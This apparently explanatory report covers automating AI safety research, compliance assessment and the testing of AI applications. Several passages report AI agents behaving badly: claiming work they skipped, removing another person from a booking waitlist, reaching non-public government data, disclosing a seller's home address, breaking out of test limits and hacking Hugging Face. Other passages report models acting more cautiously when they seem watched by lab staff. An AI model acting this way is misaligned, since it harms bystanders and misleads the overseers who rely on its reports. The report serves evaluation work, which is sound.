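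Much safety research has no score for agents to improve. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* that automating such research could convince people that a dangerous system is safe, even if no agent tries to deceive them. Many studies may reach the same conclusion because the agents behind them share training data and assumptions. Bowkis and colleagues warn that anyone who treats those studies as independent evidence will be overconfident, even if no single result is wrong. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes a more ordinary obstacle from three projects at Arcadia Impact, a research organisation. Each run produced a couple of hundred batches of jargon-filled code changes, and researchers who looked through them often got the wrong impression. The agents also tended to miss the purpose of a task when its metric measured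 that purpose poorly.

Models are poor at judging which research is worth doing. For *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton had ten safety researchers rate 135 research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers scored the proposals alone, discussed disagreements with a partner and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues then tested models on 92 pairs of proposals, using only ratings that the researchers felt sure about and pairs whose scores differed by at least two points on a five-point scale. The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked the higher-rated proposal in 60% of pairs, and the worst model did so in 41%. Random guessing would average 50%, but with 92 pairs it would often score anywhere between 40% and 60%. Baig and colleagues estimate that other experts would score 77%.

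Swapping the order of two proposals moved a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, contrary to the rubric's instructions. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026, two newer models scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. If that result isn't a fluke, the model gives higher scores for qualities that experienced researchers dislike, and a developer who used it to select proposals would do worse than by choosing at random.

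The human standard is also weak. Before the discussions and the filtering, two researchers agreed only 53% of the time, so the 77% holds only for pairs with an unusually clear winner. A reader of the *TASTE* announcement calculated that people had about ten minutes per proposal, and pointed out that Fable 5 wrote little and couldn't search the web. Both the people and the model might do better with more time. No one carried out the proposals, so the test measures agreement with researchers' taste and can't show whose choices would have led to better research.

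## Which governance tasks can a language model do, and who can rely on the result?

Like safety research, governance mixes questions that have a checkable answer with questions that call for judgement. Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants, and wants to know where it stands under the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. It could give a language model four tasks:

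| Task | Example | What counts as an error |
|---|---|---|
| Finding which rules apply | Does the Act treat the ranking tool as high-risk? | Missing a rule that applies, or listing one that doesn't |
| Turning a rule into a check | Turn a clause on sensitive data into a test of the company's records | A check that passes what the rule forbids, or fails what it allows |
| Drafting documents | Write the risk assessment | A statement that is false or that no record supports, or a known risk left out |
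| Deciding whether a system complies | Does the tool meet the Act's requirements? | Passing a system that breaks a rule, or failing one that complies |

In the first task, missing a rule is usually worse than listing one too many, because a lawyer can quickly strike out a superfluous rule but is unlikely to look for one that isn't on the list. *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (2026) provides data for testing how well models sort systems into the Act's risk levels, though legal experts still have to validate the data. Models can also accept a mistake in the question. *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (2026) cites a warning that models make false legal claims and fail to correct false premises. If the company writes that its tool is exempt because it only makes suggestions, and asks what paperwork remains, the model may answer without questioning the exemption.

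A person can edit a language model's draft before anyone relies on it, but an editor who checks only the prose won't notice a false claim. For example, the model can write that the company tested its tool on applicants over 60 when nobody did. *AIReg-Bench* (2025), which compares models' compliance assessments with those of legal experts, uses synthetic excerpts of technical documentation. A plausible document can describe a system that doesn't exist, so it is poor evidence that the work it describes took place. Each factual statement needs a link to a record, such as a test result or a dated decision, and someone has to check that record.

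### One clause, from law to test

*Executable Governance for AI* (Datla, Vurity and colleagues, 2025) presents a program that turns policy documents into rules a computer can read. The program splits a document into paragraphs and picks out those likely to contain an obligation, for instance because they use the word "shall". A language model then fills in a fixed form for each rule. A model judge checks the form for gaps and contradictions, and another model repairs them. The program merges duplicates and labels each rule as testable or not. For rules that a tester could check from a system's inputs and outputs, the program also writes sample prompts, some harmless and some meant to provoke a violation.

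One of the paper's examples comes from Article 10(5) of the AI Act. As adopted in 2024, this provision lets the provider of a high-risk system use sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin, to detect and correct bias, but only under strict conditions. Point (a) allows this only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't work. Point (f) requires the provider to record why it needed the sensitive data and why other data wouldn't work. The program extracted a rule from each point and merged the two rules into one.

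For the recruitment company, the finished form might look like this:

| Field | Entry | What a person must decide |
|---|---|---|
| Source | AI Act, Article 10(5), points (a) and (f) | Whether this is still the current text |
| Who it binds | The provider of a high-risk AI system | Whether the ranking tool is high-risk |
| When it applies | The provider uses sensitive data to detect or correct bias | Whether a column such as "postcode" reveals ethnic origin |
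| Requirement | Show that other data would not suffice, and record why | How well other data must work to "suffice" |
| Evidence | Records of data processing | Whether the reasons in the records are true |

The company could turn the form into a test by having code find every dataset with a column for ethnic origin and check that a record explains it, dated before the data was first used. A model judge could then read each record and check that it gives a reason for rejecting both synthetic and anonymised data. A person would have to decide whether the reason is good enough. Suppose anonymised data would reveal a 10-point gap between two groups' selection rates but not a 3-point gap. Someone has to decide how small a gap the company must be able to find, because the Act doesn't give a number.

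Article 10(5) also requires "appropriate safeguards" for people's rights. A program can check every day that the data is encrypted and that only three named employees can open it. But a person first has to decide that these measures are appropriate for this data, and write down the decision and the reasons. That person needs to revisit the decision only when the data or its use changes.

Merging the two points may have lost the distinction between them. Point (a) requires that other data really be inadequate, while point (f) concerns what the records contain. If the company records that synthetic data failed when nobody tried it, a test that only looks for an explanation would pass the company, even though it may still be in breach of (a).

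Datla and colleagues list similar faults among the program's recurring failures. It drops qualifiers, mishandles nested exceptions and confuses "may", "should" and "shall". In Article 10(5), reading "may" as "shall" would turn a permission to use sensitive data into a duty.

### How good were the translated rules?

According to the paper's abstract, the generated rules closely match those that people wrote, but the detailed results are weaker. People had marked 20 passages in Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act that contain rules. The program produced a rule for 11 of them on average, or 55%, with a 95% interval of about 35% to 75%. It covered 71% to 76% of the marked passages in the other three documents: a US framework for managing AI risk, the privacy rule under the US health law HIPAA, and Microsoft's standard for responsible AI.

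The entries in the forms also differed from the human ones, with an average similarity between 0.24 and 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1, depending on the document. Missed passages may explain part of this, but in a separate comparison GPT-5-mini found rules in 93% of the marked passages and the similarity was still only 0.36. Both models in that comparison are small and old by now, so a current model would probably do better. The human annotations are also an imperfect standard, because annotators agreed well on whether a passage contained a rule (a kappa of 0.83) but less well on which harm the rule was meant to prevent (0.64).

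The program labelled only 17 of the 51 distinct rules from the AI Act as testable, compared with 66 of the 77 from HIPAA. None of those 17 could be tested from the model's inputs and outputs, because they concern what a company does and documents. A tester would need the company's logs, settings or records. A testing toolchain that only queries the ranking tool would miss most of what these articles require.

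Processing the AI Act articles cost about $3.50, while Datla and colleagues estimate that an experienced annotator would need four to seven hours. But the program missed nine passages, and someone still has to read the articles to find them, which reduces the saving.

In a further experiment, Datla and colleagues used three of the HIPAA rules to filter an assistant's answers. Violations fell from 34% to 5% over 60 prompts, and from 58% to 8% on the prompts that disguised a forbidden request. A model judge identified violations using the machine-readable rule, not the law itself. If the translation had dropped an exception, the filter and the judge would both have used the faulty rule, and the result would have looked just as good. Datla and colleagues don't report how often the filter blocked answers that the law allows.

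### Ten models sit a professional exam

Models do very well when someone else has prepared the question. In *Can We Trust AI to Govern AI?*, Witherspoon, Aye and Hao (2025) gave ten models sample versions of four exams from the International Association of Privacy Professionals. Three cover privacy law, management and technology, and the fourth covers AI governance. Each had about 90 to 100 multiple-choice questions, and the models couldn't look anything up.

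Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest average, 92.1%, followed by GPT-5 with 91.3%. The smallest model, Llama 3 8B, averaged 65.3%. The association doesn't publish its scoring formula, but Witherspoon and colleagues treat about 83% as a certain pass. Eight of the ten models averaged more than that, and nine scored above it on the AI governance paper. One of the weaker areas was US state privacy law, where the models got about two-thirds of the questions right. The sample papers are on sale to the public, so some questions may have been in the training data.

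An exam question supplies the facts and four possible answers, one of which is right. It might state that a company never tried anonymised data and ask which obligation the company broke. In a real assessment, nobody states that fact. The company may claim in its documentation that it "considered alternatives", while a log shows that an engineer ran one test and an email attributes the test's failure to a software bug. The assessor has to find all three records, notice that they are inconsistent, question the engineer and decide whether one failed test is enough, a judgement on which two experts might reasonably disagree.

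Witherspoon and colleagues acknowledge that the exams don't cover all the work and judgement the profession requires. They suggest using models for narrower jobs, such as drafting privacy policies and answering compliance questions. The scores support that suggestion, because a model that scores this well can point a compliance officer to the right article of the law, where the officer can check the model's answer.

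### Small models as compliance judges

In *Who judges the judges?*, Dussert (2026) tested models on a task closer to real assessment. Dussert's free software, GovLLM, has small language models check a chatbot's answers against regulatory criteria while the chatbot is in use. To see how well they do this, Dussert collected 49 cases, each a prompt and a response, and recorded the correct answers to four yes-or-no questions about each case. One question was whether a response on a sensitive topic, such as health, encourages the user to consult a professional. The cases covered transparency, human oversight, privacy, manipulation and prompt injection, in which hidden instructions hijack a model.

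Four models small enough to run on a laptop judged the cases, with the questions in three different orders. After three formatting failures, this gave 585 runs and 2,340 answers. The table shows how often each judge gave the expected answer:

| Judge | Original order | Reversed | Mixed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 71.9% | 74.5% | 60.7% | 69.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 65.8% | 64.1% | 69.1% | 66.3% |
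| Qwen3 1.7B | 65.3% | 58.2% | 57.1% | 60.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 51.5% | 51.5% | 51.5% | 51.5% |

Mistral 7B's judgments were barely better than chance, even though question order did not affect its score and, on a separate set of prompts, its written reasons matched its scores 93% of the time. Phi-4-mini was the best judge overall, but its agreement on privacy fell from 77.5% to 52.5% when the questions were in the mixed order.

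The small models also tended to answer "compliant" by default. Sometimes a model correctly described a violation in its reasons but still marked the response as compliant. Dussert reduced this by changing the instructions to make the judge look for violations first.

A panel that assigned each criterion to the judge best at it reached 72.6%, 3.5 points above Phi-4-mini, the best single judge. Dussert chose the judges using the same 49 cases, so some of this gain is probably luck. OECD's *GovLLM*, the software's entry in an international catalogue of AI tools, lists a 10.9-point lead over the best single judge, but that is the lead over the average of all four judges. A buyer who relied on the catalogue would think the gain was about three times as large as it was.

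Dussert puts the margin of error for each criterion at 15 to 30 percentage points because each has only about ten cases. Legal experts haven't yet validated the expected answers. The study is good evidence against using these four models as the only check, but it provides little evidence about larger models, which Dussert didn't test. GovLLM is meant to send cases to a person when the judges disagree, but Dussert hasn't yet tested this in real use. Even a perfect judge of single answers couldn't decide whether a system complies with the AI Act, since many of the Act's requirements concern the company's records and procedures.

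### When can a machine-made result count as evidence?

Regulators and buyers must decide how far to trust the results of tests they usually didn't see run. Diakopoulos (2026) argues in *Auditing AI Behavior* that an audit only produces information, which others must use to hold anyone to account. The value of that information depends on the auditor's independence, access and methods.

An auditor is normally considered independent if it has no stake in the outcome. When a language model does part of the work, it also matters who developed the model. METR, for example, used an OpenAI model to read the records of OpenAI's agents. An evaluator in that position should at least repeat a sample of the work with another developer's model.

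The access an auditor needs depends on the question. Diakopoulos considers the ability to enter inputs and observe outputs the bare minimum. To find out whether someone could retrain a model to ignore its safeguards, an auditor may need the model's parameters. To check the 17 testable rules from the AI Act, an auditor would need the company's records. A model's answers can also depend on who appears to be asking. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, describes an experiment by Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, in which models gave more cautious answers to users they took for AI lab employees. The effect was small on average, but an auditor using a company's own accounts may see slightly better behaviour than the public does.

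Others should also be able to repeat the test. An automated test is easier to repeat than a consultant's assessment, because a second evaluator can rerun the same program on the same cases. The second evaluator needs the original verdicts as well as the test cases and settings, since the developer may have withdrawn the judge model in the meantime.

A named person has to answer for the conclusion. A court can question a person about why they accepted one failed test as sufficient, and a regulator can take away their licence, but neither can do this to a language model. A signature gives little assurance if the person only skimmed a thousand machine-written pages, so the report should state what that person checked themselves.

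### Evaluators in law and in practice

California has written some of these conditions into two acts on AI evaluators, which became law on 9 September 2026. One of them, SB 813, creates a state designation for "independent verification organizations" that assess the risks of AI systems. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), applicants must disclose the benchmarks and methods they propose to use, and they can't accept payment that depends on the result. Developers don't have to hire such an organisation. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed the state's standards is relevant to the case but doesn't settle it.

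The other act, AB 1405, covers audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell such an audit in California without registering. The auditor must sign and date the audit report, which must describe what the auditor couldn't examine (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). Auditors must keep the supporting documents for at least ten years and may not audit their own work. The act defines an auditor as a person, partnership or corporation, so a language model can't be one.

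AB 1405 requires auditors to explain the basis for any claim they make about the accuracy, reliability or validity of their methods. The act doesn't mention model judges, but a firm that advertises an automated judge as 90% accurate will have to describe how it knows. The act also directs auditors to follow widely recognised industry standards where suitable ones exist. Few do so far, and an ISO/IEC standard on testing AI is still a draft.

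Later in September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state officials to work faster, with the criteria for verification organisations to be published by 1 May 2027 and the main work on the registry finished by 1 December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*. Newsom also asked a group of experts to recommend stronger laws, and released their proposals on 18 November. The proposals, which are not yet law, would make independent testing mandatory during training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The experts also want the state to license auditors and consider assigning them to companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

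Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose AI models and restrict their sale. The Commission can also fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can appoint independent experts for an evaluation and demand access to the model, so it doesn't need an invitation from the developer. The Act recommends that developers hire outside evaluators but doesn't require it, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Dussert noted in May that the EU was postponing the duties for high-risk systems such as the recruitment tool to December 2027, pending formal adoption.

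At the White House on 29 September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a document pledging to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. The pledge is voluntary, and evaluators' experience so far suggests that the terms matter a great deal. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological abilities, agreed with OpenAI that it would have five working days to examine an Astra model, but it got four. According to NPR, at least 20 are often necessary under AEF-1, a standard that several evaluators have adopted.

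Evaluators who depend on AI companies for money and access also have a reason to avoid offending them. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the legislator behind AB 1405, has heard evaluators say they must be careful because they want to be let back in. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* also quotes a policy researcher who compares the arrangement to bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers could shop around for the rating they wanted. Paying evaluators from a shared fund would weaken this incentive, and Anthropic supports the idea.

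Anthropic has also begun to embed evaluators from Accenture, a consulting firm, with access similar to employees'. This should help with the shortage of time and information. But Accenture also promotes Anthropic's products to businesses, and the legal scholar Lilian Edwards told Krywko that embedding auditors is "an absolute recipe for cultural capture." Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed letting embedded evaluators publish their findings. Under his proposal, the company could remove confidential material but could not remove a finding just because it is unfavourable.

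### More oversight or more paperwork?

The case for automating this work is that people can do little of it themselves. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team. Few evaluators can afford that. An evaluator with only four days can at least run many more tests if the test cases and graders are ready on the first morning. A small company can run software such as GovLLM on its own laptop and check answers every day without sending customers' data to anyone. Dussert argues that continuous checks are needed even if the model stays the same, because a chatbot that complied at release may stop complying as people use it in new ways.

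Chiodo also argues that giving auditors a million documents is as useless as giving them none, and that they mainly need access to people. Language models make the volume of documents less of a problem, since they can search a million documents in a way no audit team can. They do less to replace access to people. If a model finds an email that blames a software bug, an auditor still has to talk to the engineer to check whether that explanation is right.

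The objection is that companies will automate the documents and skip the checks. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warns that organisations tend to do the minimum when they carry out an assessment only because the law requires it. Language models make the minimum very easy. One model could write the recruitment company's risk assessment, another could turn the AI Act into a checklist, and a third could compare the two and report no problems, even if nobody had tested the tool on an older applicant. BSA, a trade group for software companies, raises a related objection to SB 813, warning that official recognition could favour particular methods and benchmarks before they have matured.

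Both outcomes are plausible, and which one occurs depends mainly on what the automated step examines. If a program runs the ranking tool on 10,000 invented applications and compares the results for older and younger applicants, it produces new evidence about the tool, and other testers can measure the program's errors. If the program only reads the company's description of the tool, it can find gaps and contradictions but can't verify that the description is true. Regulators who accept written assessments should therefore ask for the underlying test records and rerun a sample of the tests. The list of unexamined matters that AB 1405 requires could help, provided auditors have to include every claim that they or their software checked only by reading documents.

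## What should a testing toolchain check in the system under test?

A testing toolchain can't check everything, so testers should start from what the system is for and what would happen if it failed. If an airport chatbot gives the wrong opening time, a traveller loses an hour, but a wrong number in a medical summary can delay a cancer check by years.

Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot, which began in February 2025, shows how companies make this choice in practice. It included the test that used simulated customers on Changi Airport's chatbot. The pilot paired 17 organisations that offered AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms. Sixteen of the applications were live, although seven of those were in beta or open only to selected users.

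Each organisation first named the risks that mattered most to it. According to AI Verify Foundation, inaccuracy was the most common, named for 15 of the 17 applications. Harmful content and breaches of rules specific to the use were named for nine each. The specific concerns varied a lot. The makers of a scam-checking service worried that scammers would trick it into calling fraudulent messages authentic. A company with a chatbot for Malaysian public services worried about offending religious and racial sensitivities.

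Thirteen of the 17 participants reported a shortage of test data, and testers also had little time left once they had decided what to test. Most used a few hundred test cases, and many tests took 50 to 100 hours of work. Nearly every tester used models as judges. Models graded outputs in 13 or 14 of the 17 tests, and people graded them in about as many. Coded rules came third, with nine or ten. These counts are approximate because the pilot's report gives slightly different totals in its text and its table.

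The pilot provides good evidence of what testers do but little evidence of how well their methods work. The organisers didn't ask to see the test results, so their report can't show how many serious faults the tests found or how often the judges were wrong.

### Choosing the risks and the pass marks

Some participants started from a long list of known risks and rated each one for their application. Others asked what the company and its customers were most afraid of. The long list is easier to defend to a regulator, while asking people is faster.

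The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), voluntary guidelines from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), uses the example of a medical chatbot that summarises patients' histories and advises on how urgently they need care. The chatbot might invent a condition, suggest the wrong treatment or recommend less care for some groups of patients. IMDA considers data leakage less of a concern here because only staff use the chatbot, though it advises running a small leakage test even on internal applications. But employees can be malicious too, so one manufacturer in the pilot had testers try to extract confidential designs from a chatbot that only its employees could use.

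Testers should set the pass mark before they see any results, or they will be tempted to choose one that the system has already reached. Some failures also need their own limit, which IMDA calls a "hard gate". Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies, by default requires 95% of a chatbot's responses to be safe. But a single piece of harmful specialised advice requires an investigation, whatever the overall score.

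A system can pass a hard gate and still have the fault, because a small test can miss rare failures. Detecting a 0.01% failure rate with 99.99% confidence takes about 92,000 prompts, not the roughly 10,000 that the Starter Kit repeats from the pilot. With 10,000 prompts, the chance of seeing at least one failure is only 63%.

### Which grader for which property?

The Starter Kit covers five risks: inaccuracy (including invented facts), biased decisions, undesirable content, data leakage and attacks. The table below lists invented facts separately and also covers consistency and the side effects of an agent's actions.

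| Property | Example of a test | Cheapest grader that can establish it | When it needs help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task correctness | Does the summary give the right number of polyps? | A reference answer and code to compare the two | A calibrated model judge, if a right answer can take many forms |
| Invented facts | Does the doctor's report support every claim in the summary? | Code for numbers, dates and names; a calibrated model judge with the report for the rest | An expert, if support depends on medical inference |
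| Undesirable content | Does the chatbot insult a religious group? | A calibrated model judge | An expert, if the offence depends on local culture |
| Data disclosure | Can a user extract a fake patient number that testers planted? | Code that searches for the number | A calibrated model judge, if the secret could leak in other words |
| Resistance to attack | Does a hidden instruction in a document make the agent send an email? | Code that checks whether it sent one | A calibrated model judge, if the attacker wants harmful text |
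| Consistency under rewording | Does the same question in other words get the same answer? | Code, if the answer is a number or category | A calibrated model judge, if the answer is free text |
| Fair treatment of groups | Does an applicant's score change with the name on the application? | Code that compares the scores | An expert, to decide what difference is acceptable |
| Side effects of an agent's actions | Did the agent change anything it had no right to change? | Code that compares the records before and after | An expert, if nobody foresaw the change |

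The rule behind the table is that testers shouldn't use a model judge for anything they can compute or look up. Code that compares two numbers gives the same result every time without any calibration, and anyone can read it to see why. Code has faults too. For example, a search for a patient number will miss it if the chatbot writes the digits as words. But once someone notices the fault, they can fix it and rerun the search over every old transcript at almost no cost.

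Testers can often turn a question of judgement into one that code can answer. For example, deciding whether a chatbot revealed anything confidential requires a judge who knows what is confidential. If the testers plant a fake record first, they only have to search the chatbot's replies for that record.

Fairness needs more care, and it is worth testing in two ways. The pilot's test of a candidate-screening tool used impact ratios, which divide one group's selection rate by another's. If the tool selects 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the ratio is 0.75. Code can calculate this ratio, but it doesn't show why the rates differ, and the two groups may have had different experience. Testers can also change only the applicant's sex and see whether the score changes. This isolates the effect of stated sex, but it won't detect a tool that marks applicants down for having attended a women's college.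 Someone who knows employment law still has to decide what gap is acceptable.

Model judges are still needed for tasks such as assessing translation quality and detecting veiled insults. Checking text against a list of banned words takes less compute, but it misses misspellings and sarcasm.

### Agents and the state they leave behind

Testers should check the state an agent leaves behind, such as files, bookings and database entries. The agent's own report is weak evidence of what it did, because agents sometimes claim to have done work they skipped.

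*Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety* (Chee, 2026) describes an agent in Australia that was asked to book a gym class, found a weakness in the booking system and removed another person from the waitlist. An agent like this might truthfully report that it had done what the user wanted, and it would pass a test that checked only the user's own entry. To catch the fault, testers could run the agent on a copy of the booking system and have code list every difference between the records before and after. The list should include the change to the user's entry, and any other change is a side effect that someone needs to explain.

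Comparing records won't reveal that an agent read a file it shouldn't have, because reading a file doesn't change it. Chee also mentions an experimental OpenAI agent that gained access to non-public information in an Australian government system. To detect such access, code can compare a log of the agent's actions with the permissions it had. The software around the agent has to produce the log, because otherwise the check would again rely on the agent's own report.

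In another case, Meta's Muse agent gave a buyer the home address of someone selling an item online and arranged a visit without the seller's knowledge. A log would show the message, but whether the agent was allowed to send it depends on what the seller had agreed to. If this isn't clear from the permissions, a model judge or a person has to decide.

On 14 October 2026, IMDA launched a separate starter kit for agents. According to CNA's *Singapore forms task force to strengthen defences against AI-enabled cyber threats*, testers using the kit should examine an agent's entire trajectory, including its reasoning and actions. The UK AI Security Institute also concluded from joint tests of agents with other governments that the trajectory matters as much as the outcome. However, testers shouldn't fail an agent merely for taking an unexpected route, such as a quicker permitted way to book the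 class. It is better to check the log for forbidden actions than to compare it with one approved sequence of steps.

### A hospital checks the facts before the summary

Changi General Hospital, a public hospital in Singapore, entered an application that reads the report of a colonoscopy (a camera examination of the bowel) and the laboratory's report on any tissue samples. It writes a summary with eight key facts, such as the number and size of polyps (growths that can turn into cancer), and recommends follow-up under a US guideline. Before the pilot, the hospital had graded the summaries with a ready-made quality score from an open-source tool.

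AI Verify Foundation's *CGH x Softserve* (2025) describes how the testing firm SoftServe broke this one score into smaller checks. The firm used about 100 anonymised reports, with correct answers supplied by medical experts. The hospital changed its instructions so that the application also listed the eight facts in a fixed format, and code compared each fact with the experts' answer. The code also checked for contradictions, such as a patient with no adenomas (a common type of polyp) but a recorded size for the largest one.

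The guideline works as a decision tree, a series of questions about the findings that ends in a recommendation. SoftServe wrote the tree as a program that could work out which recommendation the facts implied. Testers could then compare that recommendation with those from the application and the expert. Scoring the whole summary, for instance on whether a doctor would find it clear, makes sense only after these checks.

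A simplified guideline shows why this order matters. Suppose patients should return in three years if they have at least three polyps or any polyp of 10 mm or more, and in seven years otherwise. A patient has three polyps of 5 mm each. The summary lists two polyps but gets the other seven facts right, so it scores 88%. If the recommendation is based on those facts, the patient will return in seven years instead of three.

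Averaging over many patients can hide this completely. Imagine two versions of the application, each of which summarises 100 reports with eight facts apiece:

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong polyp counts | 10 | 0 |
| Other wrong facts | 0 | 40 |
| Average accuracy of the facts | 98.8% | 95.0% |
| Patients with the wrong return date | 6 | 0 |

Here six of version A's wrong counts fall on the wrong side of the three-polyp limit, while none of version B's errors affects the return date. Version A has the better average, but version B is clearly safer. AI Verify Foundation warns that a standard quality score may give every claim equal weight, even though a missing polyp count might be a "deal-breaker" that invalidates the score. The polyp count therefore needs its own hard gate.

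Checking only the recommendation can also miss errors. SoftServe found cases in which the recommendation was right even though some of the facts were wrong. Under the simplified guideline, this would happen if a patient had three polyps, one of them 12 mm across, and the application counted only two. It would still correctly recommend a return visit in three years, because the large polyp alone is enough to require one. But the same miscount would produce the wrong date for a patient whose polyps are all small. The Starter Kit calls tests of intermediate steps, such as counting the polyps, component testing, and recommends them even when the final output looks fine.

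The reference answers can be wrong as well. SoftServe noticed that its program didn't cover some of the guideline's unusual cases and that the reasons for some recommendations were unclear. It had planned to check the experts' answers for contradictions but didn't during the pilot. A language model also helped extract facts for the evaluation, so the method reduced reliance on models but didn't eliminate it.

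The two teams spent about 30 hours on the test. The results are confidential, so the application's accuracy isn't known, and AI Verify Foundation notes that 100 reports can't capture the variety of real ones. Extracting the facts one at a time appeared to be significantly more accurate than extracting all eight at once, which suggests a possible fix.

The test also suggests a simpler design. If a program can work out the recommendation from the facts, the language model doesn't need to write it. Running such a program on the hospital's platform would take considerable extra work or add steps for the doctors. But it would remove one source of error, whereas a better grader would only detect the resulting errors.

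### What does "faithful" mean?

Many testing tools offer a ready-made faithfulness score, which measures how well an output keeps to its source. AI Verify Foundation points out that "faithfulness" can mean either the share of claims that the source supports or the share that the source doesn't contradict.

Suppose a summary of a colonoscopy report makes ten claims. The report supports seven and contradicts one, which gives the wrong location for a polyp. The report doesn't mention the other two claims, that the patient has no family history of bowel cancer and takes no blood thinners. The summary is 70% faithful if the report must support each claim, but 90% if the report only has to not contradict it.

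The stricter meaning is right for a medical summary, because a doctor may act on a made-up statement that the patient takes no blood thinners. The looser meaning suits text that is supposed to go beyond its source. If a bank's application drafts a client email from a research note, the greeting and good wishes have no support in the note but shouldn't count as errors. The pilot's test of such an application at Standard Chartered reported separate rates for hallucinations and contradictions.

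Neither kind of faithfulness shows whether anything is missing. If an expert says a summary must contain ten facts and it contains only four of them, all correct, it is 100% faithful but 40% complete. IMDA recommends breaking a long answer into separate claims and measuring precision (the share of its claims that are accurate) alongside completeness. Which matters more depends on the use. A chatbot user who gets a short but correct answer can ask another question, while a doctor reading a summary may not know that something is missing.

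### How far have common standards come?

Two firms could test the same summariser and report its faithfulness as 70% and 90%, and both would be right by their own definitions. AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?* reports that participants in the pilot therefore asked for standards under which two testers would get the same result for the same system.

The Starter Kit is the most developed response so far. IMDA published a draft for consultation alongside the pilot's results, then released Version 1.0 in January 2026 after feedback from more than 60 companies. The draft covered four risks, and the final version added bias in decisions. It also settles the ambiguity about faithfulness by counting an output as grounded only if the source supports every claim. But it leaves each organisation to set its own pass marks, and several of the shared question sets it recommends, such as one on Singapore's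 law, were still in development when it came out.

Singapore now also uses the guidelines to assess testing firms. The co-founder of one such firm told The Straits Times that, until recently, many firms may have only run public question sets or generic attack prompts against a client's system (*New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems*, 2026). AI Verify Foundation accredited the first five firms in October 2026. Accreditation lasts a year and covers only specific kinds of testing, according to AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026), so a buyer still has to check that a firm's accreditation fits the system being tested.

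An international standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, is further away. It would set out how to assess the quality and safety of generative AI systems that take text and return text, including how to run attacks on them and interpret the results. The project began in September 2025, according to DIN's *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-8*. Singapore promoted it at a meeting of the responsible committee in April 2026, and IMDA and EnterpriseSG's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) calls it the first international standard of its kind.

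The ISO document is still a working group's draft, according to ISO, and the full committee and the national standards bodies have yet to review it. *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (IDM, 2026) notes that this process usually takes several years. ISO plans to publish the document as a technical specification, a format for subjects that aren't yet ready for a full international standard. It covers text-to-text systems, so it may offer little help with an agent that takes actions, such as deleting someone from a waitlist.

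## What should a testing toolchain check in itself?

A medical summariser may pass every test because its summaries are sound or because the toolchain misses their faults. The score is the same in both cases, so testers also have to check the toolchain. They should decide in advance how often to run each check and which result stops the test.

### Are the test items sound?

Testers can check that an item is solvable by giving the grader a reference solution, which should pass, and an empty answer, which should fail. They should do this whenever they change the item or its grader, and remove the item if either verdict is wrong.

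A testing toolchain should first check the items that no model has ever passed. Some are merely hard, but impossible ones can lower scores and may also lead agents to break out of the test's limits. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any of the company's models. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that its agents discussed with one another while hacking Hugging Face. In a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), faulty prompts made some agents believe that they couldn't solve the task within its limits. But AISI's *Incident Report* notes that agents also broke out of those limits in some runs where they had the right instructions, so making items solvable doesn't remove the risk.

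A second expert can check the labels by labelling 100 random items without seeing the existing answers. If the hospital's pass mark is 95% and the expert finds five wrong labels, even a perfect summariser might fail, so the hospital should correct the labels before it runs the test. It should repeat the label check for each new version of the test set.

A model may also have seen the items in training and memorised the answers. Testers can write new items to the same specification and compare the scores. If a model gets 90% on 200 published items and 80% on 200 new ones, the gap is 10 points, with a 95% interval from about 3 to 17. The new items could be harder, however. Testing an older model, trained before the first set came out, can help rule this out, because it should show the same gap if difficulty is the cause. Testers need to repeat the comparison for every new model, since its training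 data may be more recent. If memorisation looks likely, they should report only the score on the new items.

### Is every run accounted for?

After each batch, the number of planned runs should equal the number graded plus those that crashed, those that nobody could grade and those with no record. Suppose the hospital plans 1,000 summaries and the toolchain grades 900, of which 864 pass. The reported pass rate is 96%, just above the pass mark, but it would be 86.4% if the other 100 had all failed. The hospital shouldn't accept the pass until it knows what happened to those 100, because the program may have crashed on the longest reports, which are also the easiest to summarise badly.

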